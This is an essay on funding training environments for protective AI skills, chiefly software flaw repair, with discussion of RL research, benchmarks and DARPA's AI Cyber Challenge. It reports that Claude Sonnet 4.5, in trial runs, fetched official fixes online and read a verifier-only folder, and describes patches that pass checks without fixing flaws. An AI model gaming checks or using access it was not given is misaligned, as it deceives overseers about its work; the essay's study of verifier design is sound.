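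Private money then went into the gap he described. Corma raised $60 million, and by August 2026 some of the largest American companies had been using its first model for about six weeks. *Partnering with Corma*, by its investor Sequoia Capital, describes reinforcement learning in environments that copy real corporate networks, including their tools and noise. Corma says its model cut response times by 94%. A prospective customer would struggle to check that figure, as Anderson and Moore would have expected.

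A funder who wants to help large companies defend themselves would be entering a crowded market. Help Net Security's *Cloud Range launches AI Validation Range to safely test and secure AI* (2026) describes a commercial range where organisations can train AI agents to recognise threats and find weaknesses. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes a partner programme that lets approved security companies build OpenAI's cyber models into their own products. The case for subsidy is stronger for small organisations with no security staff and for volunteers who maintain free software, because they have much less to spend. But they may need cheap access to existing models more than they need new training environments.

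In epistemics, forecasting has commercial value because traders profit from better predictions and companies want to know how customers and competitors will behave. But a trader's profit often depends on other people not having the same forecast. The market may therefore produce good private forecasts of prices and sales but much less work on questions such as where the next epidemic will start, and the public may never see the methods. Checking claims for ordinary readers has even less commercial backing, because few readers pay for it and those who do can't stop others from using the result.

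### AI safety and governance

Some people who work on catastrophic risk think the main gap is in AI research on safety, governance and strategy. They expect that tools for forecasting and negotiation will mostly arrive anyway, because politicians and businesses want them. Fewer companies would pay for an AI system that can study how to regulate AI or judge whether a safety argument is sound. The small group of people who do this work also hold much of the useful training material, including early drafts, meeting notes and opinions about which research is good. They could supply it more cheaply than a commercial vendor could reconstruct it.

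IFP estimated that AI safety accounted for around 2% of published AI papers and received roughly $100 million a year in funding. These figures are consistent with a shortage of protective tasks, but they cover research in general and don't count training tasks.

Forecasting and negotiation tools could arrive too late to be useful even if companies eventually build them, and the most profitable versions may not be the ones that matter most in a crisis. However, the leading AI developer has a strong interest in automating safety research, since it has to control its own models. A developer whose office assistant leaks customers' data will also lose sales, and vendors already cater to that worry. The idler listing, for example, offers ready-made datasets for cybersecurity and "enterprise safety", though it doesn't define the latter.

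Commercial safety work is likely to concentrate on failures that paying customers notice. A model that misleads its developer's own safety researchers, or a country that secretly breaks an agreement on AI, could harm people who are not customers. A large shortage of tasks seems most plausible in the oversight of such cases and in governance. This inference rests mainly on incentives, because developers do not have to disclose what they train on.

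### How to measure the shortage

Barber and Denain name the subjects that environments cover but don't say how many environments cover each one. A rough count is feasible using a list of environment startups that Barber compiled and Prime Intellect's public hub, but it would miss most of the exclusive contracts and everything that developers build for themselves.

A count of environments could also mislead, because Bugcrowd's collection alone would make security look abundant. If most of those environments teach models to find common memory errors, a thousand more would add little, but a hundred sound tasks on detecting a deceptive model might add a great deal. The useful figures are how much developers spend on tasks and computing in each area, how many tasks they actually train on, and how much the skill improves on tests the model hasn't seen. Developers have most of this information but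 regard it as commercially sensitive. They might give a government institute broad ranges in confidence.

Vendors, unlike developers, know which protective tasks they designed but could not sell, and at what price buyers lost interest. That information would show where social value exceeds commercial demand more directly than any count of environments. A funder could learn some of it without waiting for vendors to disclose it, by inviting bids for a specific set of tasks. If several vendors had already built suitable tasks, the funder's money would mostly displace commercial work. If vendors could build the tasks but had never found a customer for them, a shortage would be more plausible.

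## Whether a funded environment makes a protective skill arrive sooner

Funding a protective task that no company would otherwise have bought helps only if a developer trains on it, the model learns something from it that it would not soon have learned anyway, and defenders start using the new skill. Plenty of evidence shows that training on a task improves performance on that task, but very little shows how many months sooner the skill arrives.

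### The case for small accelerations

Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argue in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) that good training data for a particular task is often hard to get, so collecting it beforehand may let a skill appear as soon as general AI capabilities allow, instead of months later. A way of scoring the task also helps, because developers train against published scores and like to use them as targets. For instance, someone who wants AI to help people avoid bad decisions could collect a dataset of known errors.

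Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think efforts to speed up an important application may gain only weeks or months if it obviously makes money. The gain could be many months or even years if the market rewards the application poorly or few people have thought of it, but they don't expect decades. They argue that even a small gain could matter because AI is improving so fast that a few months can make a large difference to what a system can do. A small push might bring a protective capability forward enough to arrive before the danger it addresses.

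That last step works only if the two capabilities were going to arrive close together. Forethought doesn't estimate how close any particular pair is.

### Displacement, obsolescence and faster AI

Forethought concedes in its appendices that a strong and lasting boost is hard to achieve. Companies may already have taken the best opportunities. If they haven't, the funder's work may displace work they were about to do, and progress may return to its old schedule once the funding stops. Automation may also make the same work trivially cheap a little later.

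AI agents can already build some kinds of training environment. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a Chinese developer's report on its model, describes an agent that creates practice tasks. The agent gathers data, writes the tools for a task, and sets a problem together with a program that checks the answer. It then gradually makes the problem harder. The developers kept only problems that their model had solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 1,827 environments. One asks for a three-day trip from Hangzhou that satisfies a long list of rules about hotels and restaurants. A funder who pays engineers to write tasks like this probably gets them only slightly sooner, at best, than agents would produce them. Records of real break-ins would be much harder for an agent to invent.

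Forethought replies that the market may take a year or two to compensate, and that even a temporary lead could be vital at a crucial time. This is a good reply, since the argument was only ever for a gain of months or a few years. Forethought also suggests choosing applications that sell badly, or work that is slow to automate because it needs people or biological experiments. But developers have less reason to train on tasks that sell badly, so a funder who chooses them to avoid displacement may have trouble getting anyone to use the result.

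Today's investments could also become obsolete, as earlier machine translation tools did after the arrival of deep learning. Forethought therefore favours near-term gains, and high-quality datasets over software tailored to one model. *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, notes that developers can reuse an environment in several training runs, though it may eventually become obsolete. A grant that takes 18 months to produce its first tasks is therefore risky, because the leading models may already pass them by then.

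Finally, the work could speed up AI as a whole. Forethought thinks this effect is very small for a negotiation tool, for example, because it is peripheral to AI research. Such a tool might attract investment to AI, but it might also draw talented people away from work on more general systems. The effect could be larger for tools that automate research, because progress in automating one field may help to automate others. For those tools, Forethought would weigh having the tool sooner against having more time to prepare for powerful AI.

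Some critics put much more weight on time. They argue that parts of AI safety research have to happen in sequence, because each group of researchers needs concepts developed by the one before, and that extra researchers can't make up for lost years. If they are right, a project could do harm even if it advanced safety research more than AI in general. This is a serious objection to funding environments for AI research tasks, but a much weaker one to funding a dataset of false claims.

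### A timing example

The numbers in this example are made up, and serve only as an illustration. Suppose that AI systems become able to carry out a certain attack in month 10 and to defend against it in month 16. People are exposed for 6 months. A funded programme then brings the defensive skill forward by *a* months. Because of spillover (the gain in harmful skill that comes from training on a protective task), it also brings the attack forward, by *s* × *a* months. Exposure now lasts:

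(16 − a) − (10 − s × a) = 6 − a(1 − s) months

The programme therefore cuts exposure by a(1 − s). The table shows the effect of bringing defence forward by 4 months. The last column covers the case where defenders take a further 5 months to start using the skill and attackers use theirs at once.

| Programme | Attack arrives | Defence arrives | Exposure | Exposure with a 5-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
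| None | Month 10 | Month 16 | 6 months | 11 months |
| s = 0.5 | Month 8 | Month 12 | 4 months | 9 months |
| s = 1 | Month 6 | Month 12 | 6 months | 11 months |
| s = 1.25 | Month 5 | Month 12 | 7 months | 12 months |

When s is 0.5, the programme removes a third of the original exposure, although attackers get their skill two months sooner. When s is 1, exposure lasts as long as before but starts four months earlier, so the programme makes things slightly worse because people have had less time to prepare. When s is 1.25, exposure also lasts longer.

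Making defence arrive before the attack is much harder than shortening the gap between them. If s is 0.5 and the gap is six months, the programme would have to bring defence forward by more than 12 months. If the gap were one month, a little over two months would be enough. Forethought's claim about small boosts is therefore plausible for short gaps but not for one of six months. A funder also has to estimate s for each kind of task. In cyber defence, s is unlikely to be close to zero because attackers and defenders both need to find flaws.

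Each month that defenders take to start using the skill adds a month of exposure. Cutting this delay from five months to three would reduce exposure by as much as the whole training programme does when s is 0.5, and it wouldn't require training a model on anything that might help attackers. Forethought suggests building better user interfaces, establishing a brand that people trust, and preparing important institutions to adopt new tools quickly. Moulange, in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, adds that someone should make a plan for helping defenders before the technology arrives, and then carry it out. If attackers are also slow to adopt new tools, only the difference between the two delays adds to exposure.

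Real skills arrive gradually, and a defence rarely stops an attack completely, but the example still shows which quantities a funder needs to know. The size of *a* depends partly on how much this kind of training can change a model's abilities.

### Teaching new skills or drawing out old ones

Reinforcement learning might teach a model new skills, or it might only make the model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. If it only does the second, an environment can't produce a protective skill until the model has learned the beginnings of it elsewhere. At most, the environment then saves the time during which the model would otherwise have succeeded only rarely.

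Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem and measuring pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. With one attempt, the trained models beat the base models, which are the same models before reinforcement learning. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version with 128 attempts each. In one training run, success on the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

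The base models could solve nearly all the problems that the trained models could. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had made good answers more common without adding new kinds of reasoning. But a distilled model, which had learned from a stronger model's worked solutions, did better than its base model however many attempts they had.

One objection is that a model with hundreds of attempts may reach the right answer by luck. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counted an attempt as a success only if the reasoning was also correct. On that measure, the trained models' advantage held for every number of attempts. Luck probably doesn't fully explain the earlier result, though. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 of the hardest school mathematics problems it solved, and found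 at least one solution with sound reasoning for 24 of them. They saw the same pattern in programming, where a model is very unlikely to pass every test by chance.

Later experiments controlled what the model knew before training. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), a model that had first learned the separate skills needed for a task then learned new ways of combining them, and it kept its advantage over its starting version with up to 512 attempts. When a model had instead memorised examples of the combined task beforehand, its starting version matched the trained one within 32 attempts. A review published two months later, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), still called the debate "fundamental and unresolved".

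Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that the effect of training depends on what the model can do at the start, so the question has no single answer. Qu trained three small models on two simple operations on a string of five digits. One moved the first digit to the end, and the other added three to the first digit (with 9 becoming 2). The models learned each operation almost perfectly, but Qu then asked them to perform two to four operations in a row, using both kinds. None solved any of the 150 test problems, even with 64 attempts at each.

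All three models then received the same reinforcement learning. Two stayed at zero, while the third, Gemma, rose to an average success rate of 48%. Qu found in the logs that Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once before the training began. Those few successes were apparently enough for it to start learning.

After seeing 100 worked examples of combined operations, one of the models that had stayed at zero could solve 6% of the test problems on its first attempt, and reinforcement learning raised this to 45%. For models that had never learned the second operation separately, 100 examples had no effect, but with 300, reinforcement learning raised first-attempt success from almost nothing to between 17% and 40%, depending on the model.

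This is a toy task with very small models, and Qu doesn't claim the results will hold for larger ones. But the results offer a sensible explanation for the conflicting findings. They also fit the argument in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) that a model needs some other help before it can learn from problems it never solves. Before paying for an environment, a funder could give a current model a few hundred attempts at a sample of the tasks. If the model sometimes succeeds, a verifier may be enough. If it never does, the funder should probably also buy worked solutions, or separate exercises in whichever skills the model lacks.

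Even if training only draws out existing skills, making them more reliable can be very valuable. Someone watching a company's network needs the right answer the first time, because no automatic check will show which of 256 answers was correct. An attacker working on a copy of a program can often keep trying until something works, and so can programmers repairing flaws if they have good tests. More reliable models might therefore help people who monitor networks more than they help attackers, though this is an inference from the pass@k results, not a finding about cyber security.

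### Gains beyond the trained tasks

Small experiments suggest that a skill carries over to harder versions of the same task but rarely to a different kind of task. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on separate mathematical skills often scored above 69% on those skills but struggled to combine them. They scored close to zero on most problems that required a new strategy.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) found more transfer in programming, where a trained model could both handle harder variants and combine skills. It suggests this is because two pieces of code can often be joined, whereas combining two mathematical methods may require a new idea. But success on qualitatively new problems again stayed near zero.

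*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training a model directly to organise two-dimensional data improved its performance on that task much more than training it on basic ways of organising one-dimensional data, which gave only small gains. If protective skills work the same way, a general programming environment is a poor substitute for one that trains the protective skill itself.

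Large developers report broader benefits. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes training a model on about 120,000 programming tasks, mostly real problems from the code-hosting site GitHub. The resulting specialist model scored 74.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, compared with 67.8% for the general model before it learned from the specialists. The developers report that training on code also improved mathematics, general reasoning and other tasks that use tools.

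But the same developers report that improving one skill can make others worse, which they call the "see-saw" effect. To address this, they trained separate specialists in areas such as search, programming and mathematics, then had one model learn from all of them. They would have needed this less if practice in one area reliably improved the others.

The DeepSeek-V3.2 developers also claim wide transfer, because their model did well on tests of tool use in environments that were not used in its training. The model was trained on more than 85,000 tasks, including 50,000 search problems and nearly 25,000 programming tasks, so its score doesn't show which tasks helped or whether a few thousand would have been enough.

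Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, doubts that skills transfer very far. He thinks models mostly become good at what they practise, and that developers are adding skills one environment at a time. He also doubts that simulations can supply most of the missing practice. The internet has much writing about most jobs but few records of people doing them, so he compares the usual training to learning chess from commentary instead of games. Programming is an exception because the code is itself the work. Reed admits he may be underestimating how well reinforcement learning generalises.

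If Reed is right, commercial training won't produce a neglected protective skill by accident, and a funder who wants that skill will have to pay for records of real protective work.

### What rising benchmark scores can show

The best-known precedent for a public test changing the course of AI comes from biology. Every two years since 1994, a competition called CASP (Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction) has asked research teams to predict protein shapes that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold first won in 2018, and its second version did so well in 2020 that many scientists considered the problem solved. IFP's *Benchmarking for Breakthroughs* (2025) says that AlphaFold depended on CASP as the field's "gold-standard assessment".

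CASP probably helped, because it gave everyone the same definition of success and tested methods on answers nobody could have looked up. But the competition had been running for 24 years when AlphaFold first won, so a good test wasn't enough without modern machine learning. AlphaFold also learned mainly from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of experimentally determined protein structures. A funder looking for lessons should give the archive at least as much credit as the competition.

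This history suggests that public money can prepare a field to benefit quickly when AI methods improve. We can't tell how many years CASP saved, because there is no similar field without a CASP to compare it with. The same problem will arise with newer public contests, including DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge.

IFP also claims that whenever a benchmark becomes widely used, the capability it measures improves. Its example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. When FrontierMath launched in 2024, no model scored above 2%. The best scores reached 25% within months and have risen much further since. But scores would probably have risen fast even without the benchmark's influence. People who write benchmarks usually choose problems just beyond what current models can do, so the next few improvements in AI will raise the score. Companies were also adding computing power and improving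 their training methods throughout this period.

A benchmark may become popular because progress has already begun, since developers like to report benchmarks on which their models are improving. Scores can also rise because the answers were in the models' training data, as happened with SWE-bench Verified.

A controlled training run is better evidence. A developer could train two copies of a model, one with the funded environment and one without, and test both on unfamiliar tasks. To convert the difference into time, the funder would need to know how quickly models were improving without the environment. If the environment adds 6 percentage points to a score that has been rising by 2 points a month, the gain equals about three months of progress.

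Even that estimate could be too high or too low. Redwood Research argues that better environments have been driving AI progress for some time, so the existing trend already includes their effect. It adds that if developers hadn't spent effort on environments, they would have spent it on something nearly as useful. This argument is about AI progress as a whole, and a funder with a protective aim may be happy to see effort move from office software to security. But if the models behind the trend had already practised similar protective tasks, the trend can't show how they would have progressed without that practice.

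A funder could get a clearer answer by commissioning environments for, say, 20 comparable protective skills and releasing 10 of them at random. If models improved faster on those 10 skills, the environments would be the likely reason. Release of the other 10 would be delayed, which may be hard to accept if a skill is urgent.

### Getting developers to use it

None of these gains will appear unless a developer trains on the environment. In the timing example, a programme that would bring defence forward by 4 months if a developer used it, but has only a one-in-four chance of being used, brings it forward by one month on average. A developer can easily ignore a published set of tasks, particularly when the computing needed for training may cost more than the tasks themselves.

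BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, advises people who build evaluations to also work on getting them adopted, by publicising them, making them quick to run, and offering to help companies use them and interpret the results. It suggests starting with a small batch and pitching it to a company, which might then pay for about 100 problems. Two people working full-time could perhaps build a first batch in a month. Funding that batch lets a funder find out inexpensively whether developers are interested before paying for thousands of tasks.

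IFP proposes counting uptake by leading AI companies as one measure of success for a government programme that commissions benchmarks. But a company can report a benchmark score without training on similar tasks, and can train on an environment without telling anyone. Even suppliers may not know how their environments are used. One founder told Epoch AI that it would be hard to say how much customers used them for reinforcement learning and how much to produce example solutions. A grant agreement could require the AI company to report how it used the tasks and how its scores changed on a separate set that the funder kept private.

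Almost any company will want an environment that makes a model better at programming in general, and its builder can easily describe it as safety work. BlueDot warns against general capabilities "dressed up in safety language" and would rather train models to use TransformerLens, a tool for examining the inside of language models, than to write better Python. The narrower task should have less spillover and is less likely to duplicate commercial work, but developers will be harder to persuade to adopt it. Money for adoption may therefore do more good for narrow tasks, for instance by paying for the computing or for an engineer to fit them into a developer's training system.

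## Finding and repairing software flaws

Repairing software suits automatic checking better than most protective work, because a computer can rebuild a program, run a dangerous file through it and see whether the program still crashes. DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran a two-year contest, the largest so far, for systems that find and repair flaws on their own. In such tests, AI systems can now write patches that pass the usual checks for most of the known flaws. It is harder to tell whether a patch is correct, and some organisations take more than a year to install one.

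### Building a repair environment

Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, built 112 repair tasks from real flaws in 84 open-source projects. Each task starts from the version of the project just before its developers fixed the flaw. It includes scripts that build the program, an input that triggers the flaw, the project's existing tests, and the tests the developers added with the official fix. The model receives the code, a description of the flaw, and sometimes the triggering input, but never the official fix or the developers' new tests.

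The verifier has four steps:

1. It rebuilds the program with the model's patch.
2. It runs the triggering input ten times, because some flaws don't show up on every run.
3. It runs the tests that the project already had.
4. It adds the developers' new tests and runs everything again.

A patch counts as a full repair only if it passes all four steps. Le and colleagues also put each official fix through these steps and kept a task only if its fix passed. This check takes little effort and can catch a verifier that rejects correct work, but not one that accepts bad work.

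The second step is easy to get wrong because a repaired program should often refuse a malicious file and exit with an error, which the verifier has to distinguish from the crash that the flaw causes. The verifier also has to detect failures in its own test setup. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) therefore allows three results: the attack works, the patch blocks it, or the test is inconclusive. Without the third result, a program that failed to build could appear repaired.

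The model must also be unable to look up the answer. In trial runs by Le and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fetched one official fix from the web, copied another from a near-identical change in the project's history, and read a third from a folder that only the verifier should have been able to open. A good patch can also fail by accident. In one task, the model wrote its own tests, as instructed, and these clashed with the tests that the verifier tried to add to the same file. Such clashes affected about 32% of tasks in one full run.

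### How a patch can pass and still be wrong

One of the 112 tasks involves a PHP function that lists the values between two endpoints. It crashed on certain mixtures of endpoint types. The developers' patch handles these mixtures correctly, while a more defensive patch raises an error whenever the two endpoints aren't both text. Both patches stop the crash and pass all the existing tests. But the defensive patch breaks any program that uses a number as one endpoint and a number written as text as the other, which PHP allows. Only the developers' new test detects this problem.

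Le and colleagues gave the full set to three generations of Claude:

| Model | Stops the crash | Passes existing tests | Passes developers' new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

The existing tests barely distinguish the models. Opus 4.7 stopped the crash in 101 tasks, but 33 of those patches failed the developers' new tests. A verifier that ended after the third step would have passed at least 27 of the 33. Some of these patches probably suppress the crash where it appears without fixing the mistake that causes it, and a model could learn to do this in almost any program.

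The last column may be too strict, though. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found many tests that required details missing from the task descriptions, and developers' tests for security fixes could have the same fault. The defensive PHP patch does remove the flaw, so its users would be safe from the attack, but they would have to fix some broken programs.

Extra information helps a model pass the check more than it improves the patch. When Le and colleagues let Sonnet 4.0 read the short program that triggered each flaw in the Go projects, the share of patches that stopped the crash rose from 69.4% to 95.2%, but the share that passed the developers' new tests rose only from 41.9% to 48.4%. Builders of training environments should probably reserve some triggering inputs for the verifier.

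### What stronger checks add

Fuzzing means feeding a program huge numbers of automatically varied inputs to see whether any makes it fail. Fuzzing a patched program may reveal another route to the same flaw. Iranmanesh and colleagues went further and had an AI agent attack each patch, using 101 known flaws in C, C++ and Java programs. In 41% of runs, after the patch had blocked the first attack, the agent found a different one that worked on the same flaw, and a second agent then had to block that too.

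The final patches blocked 84.7% of the attacks that the official fix stops and that neither agent had seen, compared with 78.1% for patches that Claude Code wrote in a single pass. Of the attacks that still worked after the official fix, the agents' patches blocked 62.5% and Claude Code's blocked 42.1%. Developers later closed 14 of these gaps in the official fixes, one of them nine and a half years after the original fix. A ground-truth dataset that treats every official fix as correct will therefore contain some wrong answers.

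An attacking agent makes the verifier more expensive and requires a model that is good at attack. If the agent finds no flaw, that is weak evidence that none exists, because it may have missed one.

Another check compares the patched program with the original on harmless inputs. *DeepDiff* (2026) describes a wrong patch that builds, passes the developers' tests and stops the crash, but changes behaviour that should have stayed the same. The comparison needs no official fix and no new tests, so engineers could use it on flaws that nobody has repaired yet. It would help less when a correct repair has to change how the program handles harmless inputs.

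Adding tests is useful only if somebody checks them. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) accepts a new test only if the correct patch passes it and the bad patch fails it.

Expert reviewers can reconstruct the cause of a flaw and judge whether a patch deals with it. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) describes their judgement as usually reliable but too slow for the current backlog. In *SoK* (2026), a study of DARPA's contest, Zhang, Park and colleagues spent about $120 on model fees to have Claude Code patch the contest's planted flaws, then a person-week reviewing the patches.

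The reviewers rejected 20 of the 53 patches that had passed every automatic check. They rejected 26 of 57 from a simpler agent. Some patches put a limit on a loop instead of fixing the reason it never ended, and one made a program draw the edges of images in the wrong colours. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The contest ran from 2023 to 2025 and had 42 entrants. After a semifinal in August 2024, DARPA (2024) awarded $2 million to each of the seven best teams. In the final a year later, their systems worked for about 143 hours with no human help. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language model credits.

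The organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs written in C and Java. They modelled most of these on old flaws but wrote them by hand, so that a language model couldn't have seen the answers in training. Some tasks covered a whole program and others only a recent change to it.

A patch earned up to 6 points, an input proving that a flaw existed up to 2, and a correct verdict on an automated warning up to 1. Teams could gain or lose up to 7 more points depending on whether they grouped the evidence about a flaw correctly. Points shrank with time, to half for a last-minute entry. The organisers tested each patch against every triggering input that any team had found, so rivals in effect supplied the hidden tests. People also checked the patches by hand afterwards, according to *PatchIsland* (2026).

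Teams lost about 6% of their score if half of their submissions on a task were wrong, and about 13% if 60% were. Theori scored more than Trail of Bits before penalties but finished 8.7 points behind after them, so it came third and received $1.5 million instead of $3 million. Team Atlanta won the $4 million first prize by a wide margin.

The official results are in DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Zhang and colleagues later published a higher count of the real flaws, those the organisers had not planted. Finding real flaws was part of the contest, and eight tasks with no planted flaw served only that purpose.

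| Flaws | Found | Patched |
|---|---|---|
| Planted, semifinal | 37% | 25% |
| Planted, final (63 in all) | 54 (86%) | 43 (68%) |
| Real, DARPA's count | 18 | 11 |
| Real, later count | 25 | 12 |

DARPA first reported 70 planted flaws in the final, then corrected the number to 63. The teams patched 43 flaws, 80% of those they found. The impressive rise since the semifinal isn't all due to the prizes. Language models improved during that year, and the organisers dropped a rule that a team's patch counted only if the team had also proved the flaw existed.

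DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task, but its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts each successful submission as a task, whether it was a patch, an input that triggered a flaw, or a verdict on a warning. The teams spent $359,000 altogether, including $82,000 on language models. Several teams often repaired the same flaw, so dividing the total by the 43 planted flaws they patched gives a much higher figure, about $8,300 per flaw. Neither the $152 nor the $8,300 includes the cost of two years of engineering.

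Much of that engineering went into keeping the systems running. One very large program needed about a terabyte of disk space, which is the most likely reason two of the leading systems stopped scoring partway through. Claude Code or the simpler agent could patch 36 of the 63 planted flaws under laboratory conditions. Zhang and colleagues, who include members of three competing teams, conclude that a system that reliably applied standard methods would have finished in the top three.

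The top two teams also had a smaller share of wrong patches than the standard agents. Experts accepted 83.8% of Team Atlanta's patches and 79.2% of Trail of Bits'. Accuracy was 31.7% for Theori and 23.3% for the fourth-placed team, mostly because each submitted bursts of invalid patches on one or two tasks. Shellphish fuzzed its patches for five minutes before submitting them, and all were correct, although it may have tried to fix easier flaws.

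### What happened to the winning systems

All seven teams released their systems as open-source software. More than half a year later, *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found them largely unusable by anyone else. The teams had built them around the contest's cloud set-up, which no longer existed. Team Atlanta's system alone needed more than 20 virtual machines. Four teams had published a version or guide for running their system locally, but an engineer still couldn't combine the best patcher from one system with the best flaw-finder from another.

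Chin and colleagues, several of them from Team Atlanta, then moved the winning system to a common framework that runs on ordinary machines. There it found 10 previously unknown bugs, three of them serious, in 8 open-source projects. This suggests that the original system was good at finding bugs but was packaged in a way that made it hard to run elsewhere.

The semifinal and final prizes totalled $22.5 million. DARPA and its partner agency for health research added $1.4 million, about 6% of the combined sum, for teams to integrate their technology into critical software. A funder who repeats the exercise should probably reserve more for integration, and require each system to run on an ordinary machine before paying the last instalment.

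### Repair benchmarks and training

Four benchmarks from 2025 measure different things. CyberGym is the largest, with 1,507 flaws from 188 projects. It tests whether a model can produce an input that triggers a known flaw in the old version of a program but not in the fixed one. It doesn't test repair. The best system at launch succeeded on about 12% of the flaws.

At launch, the best results on SEC-bench were 18% for triggering flaws and 34% for repairing them. SEC-bench built its tasks automatically for $0.87 each, so paying engineers to write similar ones may not be worthwhile. PatchEval covers 1,000 flaws, but only 230 come with a program that the verifier can run. AutoPatchBench has 136 flaws in C and C++ programs, and checks patches with further fuzzing and a comparison against the official fix.

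Those launch scores are too old to show what current models can do. Opus 4.7's scores of 90.2% and 60.7% on Le and colleagues' tasks are a better guide, and the gap between them shows why a benchmark's verifier matters as much as its size.

Researchers have also begun to train models to repair flaws. *BoostAPR* (2026) uses real reports of ordinary bugs rather than security flaws, with tests that the training software can run, and rewards a patch that passes all the tests. According to *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), researchers who train models on security flaws often have no reliable way to run the code, so several projects reward a patch for resembling the official fix. *A Survey of LLM-based Automated Program Repair* (2025) describes another project, Vul-R2, whose reward combines this resemblance with a second model's opinion on whether the patch removes the flaw.

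Scoring a patch by its resemblance to a known correct one is a poor substitute for running the program, because it will give low scores to correct patches written in an unusual way and high scores to nearly identical patches with one fatal mistake. In one Java library that Iranmanesh and colleagues describe, the first official fix contained a faulty check that remained for more than nine years. The later fix changed little except that check, so a reward for resemblance would hardly have distinguished the two fixes.

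*Semantics-Aligned, Curriculum-Driven, and Reasoning-Enhanced Vulnerability Repair Framework* (2025) attributes the problem to datasets, which lack working builds and tests on a large scale. Bugcrowd already sells hundreds of thousands of security environments to AI developers, so the shortage may be mainly of open environments that academic researchers can use. A funder could perhaps fill that gap, though cheap automatic construction could soon reduce it.

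It isn't clear how much a model gains from such training. The specialist model behind MiMo-V2-Flash scored about six points higher than the general one at fixing ordinary bugs, but the gain could be smaller for security flaws, because passing the tests is weaker evidence that a security flaw is gone.

A more informative experiment would be to train two copies of one model to repair the same flaws. The first would be rewarded for patches that stop the crash and pass the existing tests. The second would be rewarded only for patches that also pass hidden tests and withstand a renewed attack. Experts could then review patches from both without knowing which copy wrote them. If the second copy's patches were clearly better, funders would have a good reason to pay for stronger verifiers.

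### What limits defenders now

Finding flaws no longer seems to be the main difficulty for widely used open-source software. In June 2026 OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits began a programme that pairs engineers and AI models with the people who maintain such software. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reported hundreds of bugs in the first week, along with 64 proposed code changes and 51 issues across 19 projects. These figures count what the programme submitted, not what maintainers accepted. Trail of Bits described the maintainers as "already-stretched" and facing a flood of AI findings, which they have to sort into real flaws and plausible mistakes. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) says that finding flaws does not protect users on its own.

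Chin and colleagues report that curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying for bug reports after AI-written submissions overwhelmed its reviewers. The maintainers of FFmpeg, which processes video, criticised Google for reporting genuine bugs without patches. Training models to find more flaws would add to maintainers' work unless the models also learned to supply a patch with convincing evidence that it is correct.

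A correct patch protects users only after they install it. IFP's *Operation Patchlight* (2025) cites an average of 491 days for critical security updates to reach hospital equipment. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) quotes a security firm that saw an attacker build a working attack nine hours after a critical flaw was disclosed. The experts Axios consulted expected a period in the next two to three years when attackers would already be automating but defenders would not yet see the gains from AI.

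Suppose developers need three weeks to write a patch and a hospital takes 491 days to install it. If an AI system wrote the patch in 45 minutes, the average in DARPA's final, the total delay would fall by only about 4%. Halving the installation time would cut the delay by 48%. Hospital equipment is an extreme case, and writing patches faster matters much more for a browser or phone that updates itself.

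Repairs are delayed partly because many organisations run old versions of a program, which the new patch doesn't fit. A computer can check an adapted patch, since the same tests and the input that triggers the flaw often still apply. In *Benchmarking Automated Security Patch Backporting* (2026), the best tool, PortGPT, produced a patch that blocked the attack and passed the developers' test in 36 of 45 cases. A funder of repair environments could reasonably start with adapting patches.

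IFP proposes spending $2.4 billion over three years on Operation Patchlight, which would pay for both fixing software flaws and installing the patches. That is about 100 times what DARPA's contest paid in prizes and integration awards. Of this, $1.4 billion would fund groups that use AI to find and fix flaws in important open-source code, including the staff who inspect patches and contact maintainers. The other $1 billion would go to companies and non-profits building AI assistants for the administrators of hospitals, power plants and similar infrastructure. The assistants would suggest changes when a new patch conflicted with other software. IFP also wants AI companies to give maintainers early access to new models, and to provide infrastructure defenders with $1 billion worth of free or cheap AI a year for five years.

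IFP puts the cost of cyber incidents in American health care at more than $15 billion in 2023. The programme would cost $800 million a year, so it would cover its direct cost if it reduced health care losses by about 5%, before counting savings in any other industry. But IFP doesn't estimate how many incidents the programme would prevent.

The proposal sets aside no money specifically for training environments. It relies on commercial models to keep improving and pays for defenders to use them, which fits what maintainers have reported in 2026. Funding large-scale discovery now looks less urgent than when IFP wrote the proposal, and funding patch inspection looks more urgent.

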